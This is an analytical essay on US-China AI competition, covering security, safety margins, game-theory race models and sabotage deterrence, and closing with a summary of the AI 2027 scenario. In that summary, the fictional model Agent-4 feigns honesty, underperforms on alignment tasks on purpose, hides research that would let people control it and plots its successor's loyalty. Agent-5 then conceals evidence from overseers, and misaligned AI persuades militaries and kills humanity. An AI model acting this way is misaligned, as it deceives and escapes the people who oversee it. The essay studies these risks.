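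It would also have a reason not to sell those models. A competitor with public access can collect a model's answers and train its own model on them (distillation) without breaking into the company. Even a customer who copied nothing could measure what the model could do and learn that a new approach worked. Keeping the model in-house prevents both but gives up the revenue.

AI companies have to start protecting their models from theft early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, and AI companies generally reach level two or three. Level five would protect a company from a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They think a company is very unlikely to reach even level four through quick fixes over a few months. An intelligence explosion could therefore make a model much more valuable to a thief before its owner could protect it.

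Secrecy that guards against theft also hides dangers from outside researchers and legislators. Outside researchers mostly study released models. If a laboratory kept its models private for six months while AI made its research ten times as fast, those researchers would be studying systems that were out of date by five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Legislators would face the same problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that public debate and democratic accountability need time and openness, and that a race reduces both.

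### How secrecy feeds the race

A foreign government sees the same outdated models. Suppose the follower knows it is six calendar months behind, but knows only that the leader's multiplier is between two and ten. Once both have crossed the threshold, the gap could be 12 to 60 months of ordinary progress. A government preparing for the worst case assumes 60 months, so it spends more, relaxes its own checks and hides its own results. The leader then faces the same uncertainty about the follower's progress.

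If automation were actually doubling the speed of AI research, openness could calm both sides, but if it were making research ten times faster, openness might frighten the follower more than secrecy did. In that case, the leader could reassure its rival only by slowing down or accepting limits on what it did with its lead.

The pressures for speed and secrecy can conflict, because strict security slows research. Researchers who aren't allowed to discuss their work repeat each other's mistakes. Background checks delay hiring and exclude some talented people. Automated researchers are most useful when they can read all of a company's code and experimental results, but that access also makes them a good target for spies.

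Suppose strict security cut the leader's multiplier from ten to eight. Over six months, the leader would make 48 months of ordinary progress instead of 60. If a theft at the end of the six months would wipe out all of the leader's gain, and strict security were certain to prevent it, the security would be worth the slowdown if the chance of theft without it were above one in five. The chance would have to be higher in practice, because no security is certain to work.

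A company might still refuse, because it would immediately lose 12 months of progress to its American competitors, while much of the damage from a theft would fall on the country as a whole. Companies under heavy commercial pressure may therefore choose less security than their government would like. The government could require the same protection from all of them, but this would delay its own country's laboratories, which the race gives it reasons to avoid.

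### Whether a lead buys time for safety

A country that is far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead, and Aschenbrenner uses this as an argument for competing hard. He expects the leader might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead could stop for that long and still lead by 18 months, but one only two months ahead would have no margin, and he thinks it would almost certainly keep racing. He proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for safety rules.

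In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched in AI. He suggested that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months of it on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

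The Anthropic co-founder doesn't want China to use a slowdown to overtake the US. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepts that the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own. His proposals for protecting that lead include restricting chip exports to China and acting against model theft and unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic similarly argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

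A country can extend its lead by developing AI faster or by slowing its rival. If the United States extends its lead by denying China chips, American laboratories don't have to hurry and could use the extra time for safety. But China might see the restrictions as an attempt to dominate it and speed up its own programme, which would shrink the lead again.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that pursuing a lead uses up the time the lead is supposed to provide. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. They also draw on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe only while AI capability stays below the level its developers can handle. Tests can show when a system is about to cross that level, but they help only if the developers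 can stop. Racing makes stopping harder, which makes much of the existing safety research less useful.

To compare the two arguments, suppose two equally matched countries would each need four years to reach a critical level of capability without racing. One of them races, gets there in two years and then spends six months of its two-year lead on safety. It has two and a half years for safety work instead of four, having given up two years with weaker systems for six months with a system at the critical level. The trade is worthwhile only if a month with the stronger system is worth at least four months with the weaker ones. If the other country speeds up just as much, neither has a lead to use for safety work, and both have lost two years of work with weaker systems.

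Amodei gives a reason to value the later months more. He thinks the early pause some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because trying to solve alignment with the models of the time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. More capable systems can also do some of the safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge both points, but reply that alignment is only part of the problem. Laws against misuse and agreements to prevent war depend on people and institutions, which better AI can't speed up in the same way.

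Whoever holds the lead also has to choose to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes an American government that cares about a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about aligning superintelligence. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. A government that expected a lead to be decisive might also prefer to use it against its rival.

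In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He now proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so that slowing down would not depend on each company's willingness to lose ground.

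The safety margin argument is a good reason to use an existing lead carefully but a weaker reason to race for a new one. Racing brings no safety benefit if the rival keeps up or the winner refuses to slow down.

### Whether companies would race without China

American companies have reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with China. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of technology companies racing for market share and investors' money. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Amodei blames commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom.

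The public rankings support this objection. In the March 2026 Arena ratings, the four leading American companies were closer to one another than to Alibaba. An American company that paused for a month would therefore worry more about losing customers to another American company than to Alibaba. Many pressures would remain if China had no AI industry, including the pressure to shorten tests, keep methods secret and put chips into research.

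National rivalry affects whether a government restrains AI companies more than it affects how fast they move. Rendall and colleagues observe that states can sometimes stop a race to the bottom through regulation, but that this is much harder across borders. Congress could require every American laboratory to spend an extra month on testing without putting any of them behind the others, but it could not require the same of Chinese laboratories. Commercial competition could therefore account for most of the speed, while fear of China kept the government from limiting it.

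Events in September 2026 fit this account. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's proposal, even though their companies compete with his. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Kumari reports that his reason was the need to stay ahead of China. But executives risk little by supporting a slowdown that the government is unlikely to organise. Trump might also have opposed new rules for other reasons and used China as a convenient argument.

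A more revealing test would change either national or commercial rivalry and leave the other alone. Suppose inspectors confirmed that China had stopped training more powerful models, while American companies kept competing for customers. If those companies and their government carried on at the same pace, commercial rivalry would be enough to explain the speed. If Washington instead accepted limits it had previously refused, fear of China had been preventing restraint. The reverse test would start with a binding limit on how fast every American laboratory could develop AI. If Washington lifted that limit because a Chinese laboratory released a strong model, that would point to national rivalry.

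Ordinary news about Chinese progress is harder to interpret. DeepSeek's release of R1 threatened both American companies' sales and the national lead, so either threat could have prompted a faster American response.

Secrecy may provide clearer evidence of a national race, because companies and governments want to hide different things. A company protects its methods from competitors but wants to sell its best product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, partly because researchers still moved between laboratories and countries and many developers published their models' weights. A national race would be more likely than commercial competition to end those practices, even where ending them cost companies money. If laboratories began to withhold profitable models at their government's request, share them with its security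 agencies and turn away skilled foreign researchers, competition for customers would not explain it.

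## Game-theory models of racing, sabotage and restraint

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A model of an AI race gives each side a payoff for winning, losing or suffering a disaster. Analysts then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own. Such models can show how large a lead or how bad a disaster has to be before caution becomes the better choice, but they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

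### How a race erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

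A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D points. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, so a D of 0.2 means the lead is a fifth of that gain. If full precautions took ten months, this would be a two-month lead.

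If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − D. The follower's expected payoff is then about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when:

s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e

To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety at or below D/e, the level that Armstrong and colleagues also find. If D/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

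With D = 0.2 and enmity e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The follower's expected payoff is then about 0.6 whether it overtakes or stays behind, so it gains nothing by reducing its own safety to overtake. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9 instead, the follower could expect almost 0.7 by overtaking, compared with 0.675 by staying behind.

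In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between rivals increases the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead. They suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

The 80% figure depends on an extreme assumption about the follower's preferences. A team with e = 1 considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, which might kill everyone. The model also assumes that the teams judge the risk correctly. A government that overestimated its AI's safety could take the same risk with much less enmity toward its rival.

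Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. When all capabilities are public and range from 0 to 1, the average gap between the top two falls from one third with two teams to one sixth with five. At e = 1, this raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's. They draw each capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

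| μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table, but the United States and China already know too much about their own chips and models for it to apply. They can still choose how much to reveal to each other. In the same table, openness is safer than secrecy when μ and enmity are both low, and more dangerous when μ is high.

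Teams take risks in different situations depending on whether they know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low, so the winner is likely to be reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, teams take risks whenever they are closely matched, even if both are very capable.

This model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep its payoffs but allow for luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then:

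chance that state 1 wins = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, because each precaution a state drops raises its chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but drop precautions when they learn they are close. In one set of simulations with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy until m reached about 6, and more dangerous above that.

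The race for the atomic bomb shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It greatly increased its spending and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, devoted a smaller share of its effort to safety.

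Automated research could have a similar effect if laboratories found that running more AI researchers reliably produced better models. The paper predicts that states that foresee rapid progress will see the race as more decisive. The volume by Kreps and colleagues includes a proposal that a faster, more open race would be more stable. This prediction is a problem for that proposal because, in the paper's model, openness is most likely to backfire when the race is both close and decisive.

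An intelligence explosion could also increase enmity, even between countries whose relations hadn't changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because losing the race would badly damage a state's security. China might not much mind the United States building a slightly better fighter jet first, but it would mind a technology that could defeat its nuclear forces.

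The paper also models races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, which seems likely if both countries keep developing AI. These races are more dangerous because each country still loses ground by being careful, but its care does less to reduce the risk of disaster, since the other country's system might fail anyway.

### When restraint is in a country's interest

In these models the states are already racing and choose only how carefully to do it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American research organisation RAND (2025), examines whether two countries would race at all. In its model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice.

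The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to reach AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half.

For example, suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Choices | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 25 |
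|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival does not | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| Its rival accelerates, it does not | 34 | 19 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. So both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if neither had accelerated, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the same structure in the popular argument that if "we" don't build AGI, "they" will.

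When c is 25, accelerating alone is no longer worthwhile, so if both countries keep to the baseline, neither has a reason to change. If both are accelerating, neither has a reason to change either. This is a coordination game, because each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The boundary between the two games is where c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected benefit of accelerating alone. In the example, this is 0.2 × 80, or 16.

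A country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, even when c is 25. This result depends on the assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one. If the second country's acceleration added more than 16 points to the shared cost, each country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues list this possibility among the limitations of their model.

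Another version of the model has many rounds, and AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Two countries can agree to keep to the baseline and threaten to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. The threat works if p is high and mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration.

In this model p stays the same from round to round, but automated research could lower it. If AGI might arrive next month, a threat to retaliate over the next ten years would do little to deter either country from breaking an agreement. The model therefore implies that the two countries have a reason to negotiate before AGI seems close. The threat also works only if each country can detect when the other has broken the agreement.

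*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each country's own interests. In its model, two countries choose between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. The model assumes that a racing country causes a catastrophe in 15% of its wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and that a pausing country never causes one.

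As in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the stronger country is more likely to win but luck plays a part. The authors call the amount of luck σ. When W is 1, losing safely is worth 0, so a C of 3 means that the step from defeat to catastrophe is three times as large as the step from victory to defeat. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, their formulas give these stable outcomes:

| Stable outcome | Countries evenly matched | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
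|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Either both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched countries can sustain a moratorium once C passes 1.6, but until C reaches 8.9 they must trust each other, because each would race if it expected the other to. A leader 0.2 ahead has less to lose by pausing, because it would probably win even if both paused. Once C reaches 3.6, the follower would rather pause than race if the leader pauses, and the moratorium no longer depends on trust.

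A moratorium is easier to sustain when the prize is smaller or luck matters more. If W falls to 0.7 between evenly matched countries, a pause becomes possible once C exceeds 0.8 and no longer requires trust once C exceeds 5.9. If W stays at 1 but σ doubles, those thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2. An intelligence explosion could make a moratorium harder to sustain by making the prize larger and the result more predictable. But if governments thought it also made a catastrophe worse or more likely, they would have more reason to pause.

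The model makes pausing look more attractive than a real moratorium would be. In its formulas, one country always wins, so even when both pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely. A real moratorium might last for decades, postpone large benefits, or collapse after one side had used it to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly regard loss of control as very harmful. They cite public warnings by AI researchers in 2023, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the safety institutes that followed. These show growing concern but can't show that any government puts that harm, C, above the threshold for pausing. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown could reflect a low estimate of C or a belief that China would keep racing.

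### The Manhattan Trap

The two models above leave open how large the danger is. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing must also accept that racing is extremely dangerous. The title refers to proposals for an American AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund such a programme to acquire AGI.

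In their account, the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including over nuclear-armed rivals, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

On those premises, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman think the option of a non-nuclear attack could make China more likely to strike, because it might expect a weaker response.

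They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand the stakes, but this contradicts the premise that states are well informed. The United States might keep the project secret, which they consider unlikely given the infrastructure it would need. Or China might believe that it could win, which requires a close race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner takes the fewest precautions when the race is close and the rivals are hostile.

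The premises also imply a danger of losing control. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in capability. Katzke and Futerman argue that control is hardest to maintain during such a jump. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it.

Even an AI that stayed under control could give the few people who commanded it more power than a democracy's checks and balances could contain. A country that developed such an AI quickly and in secret would have little chance to debate how to prevent this.

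Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected its rival to race. They call this a trust dilemma. It has the same structure as the RAND model when c is 25.

The argument is much weaker against people who reject its premises. A government that wanted better AI for economic growth, or for a modest military advantage, would frighten its rival less and have less reason to fear a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that preserving a general technological lead, which was the main aim of American policy when they wrote, doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

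Automated research could make that distinction hard to maintain. A company might use AI researchers to improve its commercial products and start an intelligence explosion even if no government had decided to pursue superintelligence. This also weakens the paper's case for an agreement, which includes the claim that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. But a company can use the same chips to serve customers during the day and run AI researchers at night.

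### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

A follower that can't win the race might try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on this threat and call it mutual assured AI malfunction. It is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the attacker would be destroyed in return. Under their proposal, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The methods range from secretly degrading training runs to physically damaging data centres.

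If the threat of sabotage works, the leader doesn't make its bid because it knows the bid would fail. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round game between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated. Root finds that powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds the growing risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

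*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, finds the idea useful but the threat not credible. It argues that neither country could mount the necessary attack without nuclear weapons, and that even if the follower could, it would have difficulty timing the attack, making it last and controlling the response.

To attack in time, the follower has to know what the leader is doing. In the example of two projects six calendar months apart, if the follower took three months to notice that the leader had crossed the threshold and agree on a response, the gap would grow from six months of ordinary progress to 33. The leader's cyber defences would probably have improved too.

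A single act of sabotage might also achieve little. If a cyberattack stopped the leader's research for one month, the leader would still be five calendar months ahead. The follower would have to stop the leader's work for six months in total to catch up. Destroying data centres would cause a longer delay, but the leader would be much more likely to treat it as an act of war.

Deterrence also depends on the leader knowing what would provoke an attack. A nuclear test or an invasion is a fairly clear event, but automation can advance gradually. Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research within six months, and no single day in that period was an obvious moment to attack. If China set its threshold for attacking too low, it would be threatening war over ordinary commercial research, but if it set the threshold too high, the leader might be able to defend itself before reaching it.

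A covert attack that looks like a software fault may delay the leader without provoking retaliation, but it won't deter a leader that doesn't know a rival caused it. An open attack is a clear warning, but it makes retaliation more likely.

A government considering a preventive attack would have to weigh the chance of success against the risk of escalation. Suppose China's leaders thought an attack had a 30% chance of preventing American dominance and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. The attack would make sense to them if they considered American dominance more than one sixth as bad as nuclear war. If the chance of success were only 5%, the attack would make sense only if they considered American dominance worse than nuclear war.

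Supporters of the idea can reply that an uncertain threat can still deter. The American government might slow down to avoid even a small chance of losing data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But it might instead spread its chips over more sites, move them underground or conceal its progress. Those steps would make it harder for China both to attack and to confirm that the United States was holding back.

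The threat of sabotage is therefore more likely to slow a race that both sides can observe than to stop an intelligence explosion already under way. It could also encourage the follower to strike early.

### A lead that changes during the race

All these models simplify heavily. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, although companies do most AI research and governments change after elections. Most assume that precautions only slow development, but safety work can help a developer if an unreliable AI system doing research would waste the developer's time. Most also end when one side wins, although the country that finished second might copy the winner or keep building its own system.

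The most serious omission in these models, when applied to an intelligence explosion, is that the lead could change within months. Armstrong and colleagues set each team's capability before the teams choose their level of safety, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their game has only one round, and expect that in a longer game, countries would pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of their rival.

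In the example of the six-month lead, suppose a team could always gain 30 months of ordinary progress by dropping all precautions. When the leader crosses the threshold, it is six months of progress ahead, so D is 0.2 and the chance of disaster at e = 1 is 80%. Three months later it is 33 months ahead, D is above 1, and the leader can be completely safe. In the version with a ceiling on capability, the follower starts to catch up after six months. By month 11 the gap is down to ten months of progress, and the chance of disaster is back up to 67%.

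The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on when the teams make their choice. Real governments would try to anticipate these changes. A follower that expected the gap to widen would have most reason to cut corners or attack in the first few months, while it could still affect the result. The leader would have a reason to rush through the same period and leave its precautions for later, so it would take its greatest risks with the first AI systems able to do the research themselves.

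A wide gap also would not always make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its dangers. In its model, a weak or only moderately hostile follower doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues, a larger gap increased the risk when enmity was high. This may be because a government that expects to lose everything sees little reason to be careful.

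## The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a written scenario about an American and a Chinese AI project. Most game-theory models of an AI race fix the size of the lead before anyone makes a choice, but the scenario lets the lead change from month to month and shows how people respond. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone, and in the other, the United States comes to dominate the world.

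### Authors and method

The lead author of AI 2027 is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material in a livelier style.

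Kokotajlo had published a similar forecast in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, praises that forecast's accuracy but lists some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022.

The team wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up its own development, and the team thinks events could plausibly run about five times faster or slower than in the story.

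AI 2027 presents its scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. The "race" ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. The "slowdown" ending was written next, as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. AI 2027 treats slowing down as the better choice but rejects many of the decisions that characters make in both endings.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible while keeping its level of detail. He accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. A story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of coming true. *AI 2027* is therefore better at showing how one event could lead to another than at showing how likely a race is.

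### From coding assistant to stolen model

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals in late 2025. OpenBrain decides that the best way to beat them and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is to build AI that is good at AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets its research progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI.

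Agent-1 is now worth stealing because it could speed up China's research by nearly 50%. OpenBrain's security can stop only weak attacks. The company has a capable security team but mostly blocks it from adopting policies that would slow research.

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race. He orders Chinese AI companies to share their work, and over the next year their best researchers join a collective that DeepCent leads. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

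Centralisation gives DeepCent more chips, but its algorithms are still worse than OpenBrain's because OpenBrain has better AI to help with research. China's intelligence agencies therefore plan to steal a model. They expect to succeed only once, since OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its defences. They can steal Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain becoming too secure to steal from.

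In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain doesn't release it, partly because it could be dangerous and partly because the company wants to use it for research. The only people who know what it can do are a small group inside the company, a few dozen American officials, and the Chinese spies who have infiltrated OpenBrain.

OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government in February. Defence officials are most interested in its hacking ability. The President decides against nationalising the company and demands better security instead, but China steals Agent-2 before the new measures can stop it.

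The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in return. They do little damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to the Tianwan site and cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan, and American soldiers and intelligence officers join OpenBrain's security team.

### How the lead shrinks and the gap grows

With Agent-2's help, OpenBrain develops Agent-3 in March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming is only part of research and extra programmers help less and less. In June, algorithmic progress becomes ten times as fast, but overall AI progress is only about five times as fast as normal, because about half of it used to come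 from adding computing power, which still grows at its old rate.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 for its own research. In May its staff have to get security clearances, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, as well as some people who sympathise with AI safety and who it fears might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean only public deployment. When its American rivals begin to catch up in July, it releases a cheaper and weaker version called Agent-3-mini.

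By August, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. DeepCent is two calendar months behind, down from six a year earlier, but the gap in ability has grown. At a multiplier of 1.5, the earlier six months equaled at most nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over the two months before August. If it rose steadily, those two months equaled about 35 months of ordinary progress.

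While AI only doubled or tripled the pace of research, officials in Washington could think of it as something like a good personal assistant. Now that research is moving even faster, they worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, or that a six-month lead could leave a country unable to defend itself against cyberattacks. They tighten chip export controls and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy. They also prepare plans to give OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies and to bomb data centres in China.

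China's leaders reach similar conclusions but have more reason to want a deal, because China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power while American companies together have 70%. Chinese diplomats propose arms control, but American officials would rather extend their lead. Some Chinese hawks want to act against Taiwan, where a single company makes most of America's AI chips.

### The committee's decision

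In September OpenBrain develops Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. Its training mainly rewarded success at tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. The system has learned to look honest while pursuing its own goals, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 may be working against the company. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it becomes better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it often considers deception and taking power. Each of these results could be a false alarm.

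The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. OpenBrain's leaders consider this but worry that DeepCent, two months behind, would take the lead. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government responds to the public outcry by setting up a committee of company leaders and officials to oversee OpenBrain.

Some researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 could let AI take over. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose the American lead, unless the government sabotaged DeepCent or quickly negotiated a treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive suggests more safety training and monitoring, which would let the work continue at nearly full speed.

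### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick changes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, which is far more capable than Agent-4 and loyal to it. Agent-5 learns what evidence would alarm the committee members and makes sure they never see any.

DeepCent is three months behind by November, and China's leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. He fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that AI itself might be dangerous. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees to continue.

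In 2028 each country's AI systems persuade its military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both militaries give AI more control, and both countries build robot factories. The two sides make peace in 2029 by agreeing to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one. But both countries' systems are misaligned and have designed the new one to serve their own goals. In 2030 the new system kills nearly all of humanity with biological weapons, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

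In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory and brings in dozens of outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies, which contradict one another, and discover that Agent-4 has been hiding research that people could use to control it. OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1's multiplier is 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

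OpenBrain loses its lead by December. The government has already closed the leading projects of five other American companies and sold most of their computing power to OpenBrain to help it regain the lead. OpenBrain now has half the world's computing power, five times as much as China. China's leaders fear that they will never catch up and consider war if they can't get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause and several kinds of international body, but the two governments do nothing because neither trusts the inspections or wants to appear weak.

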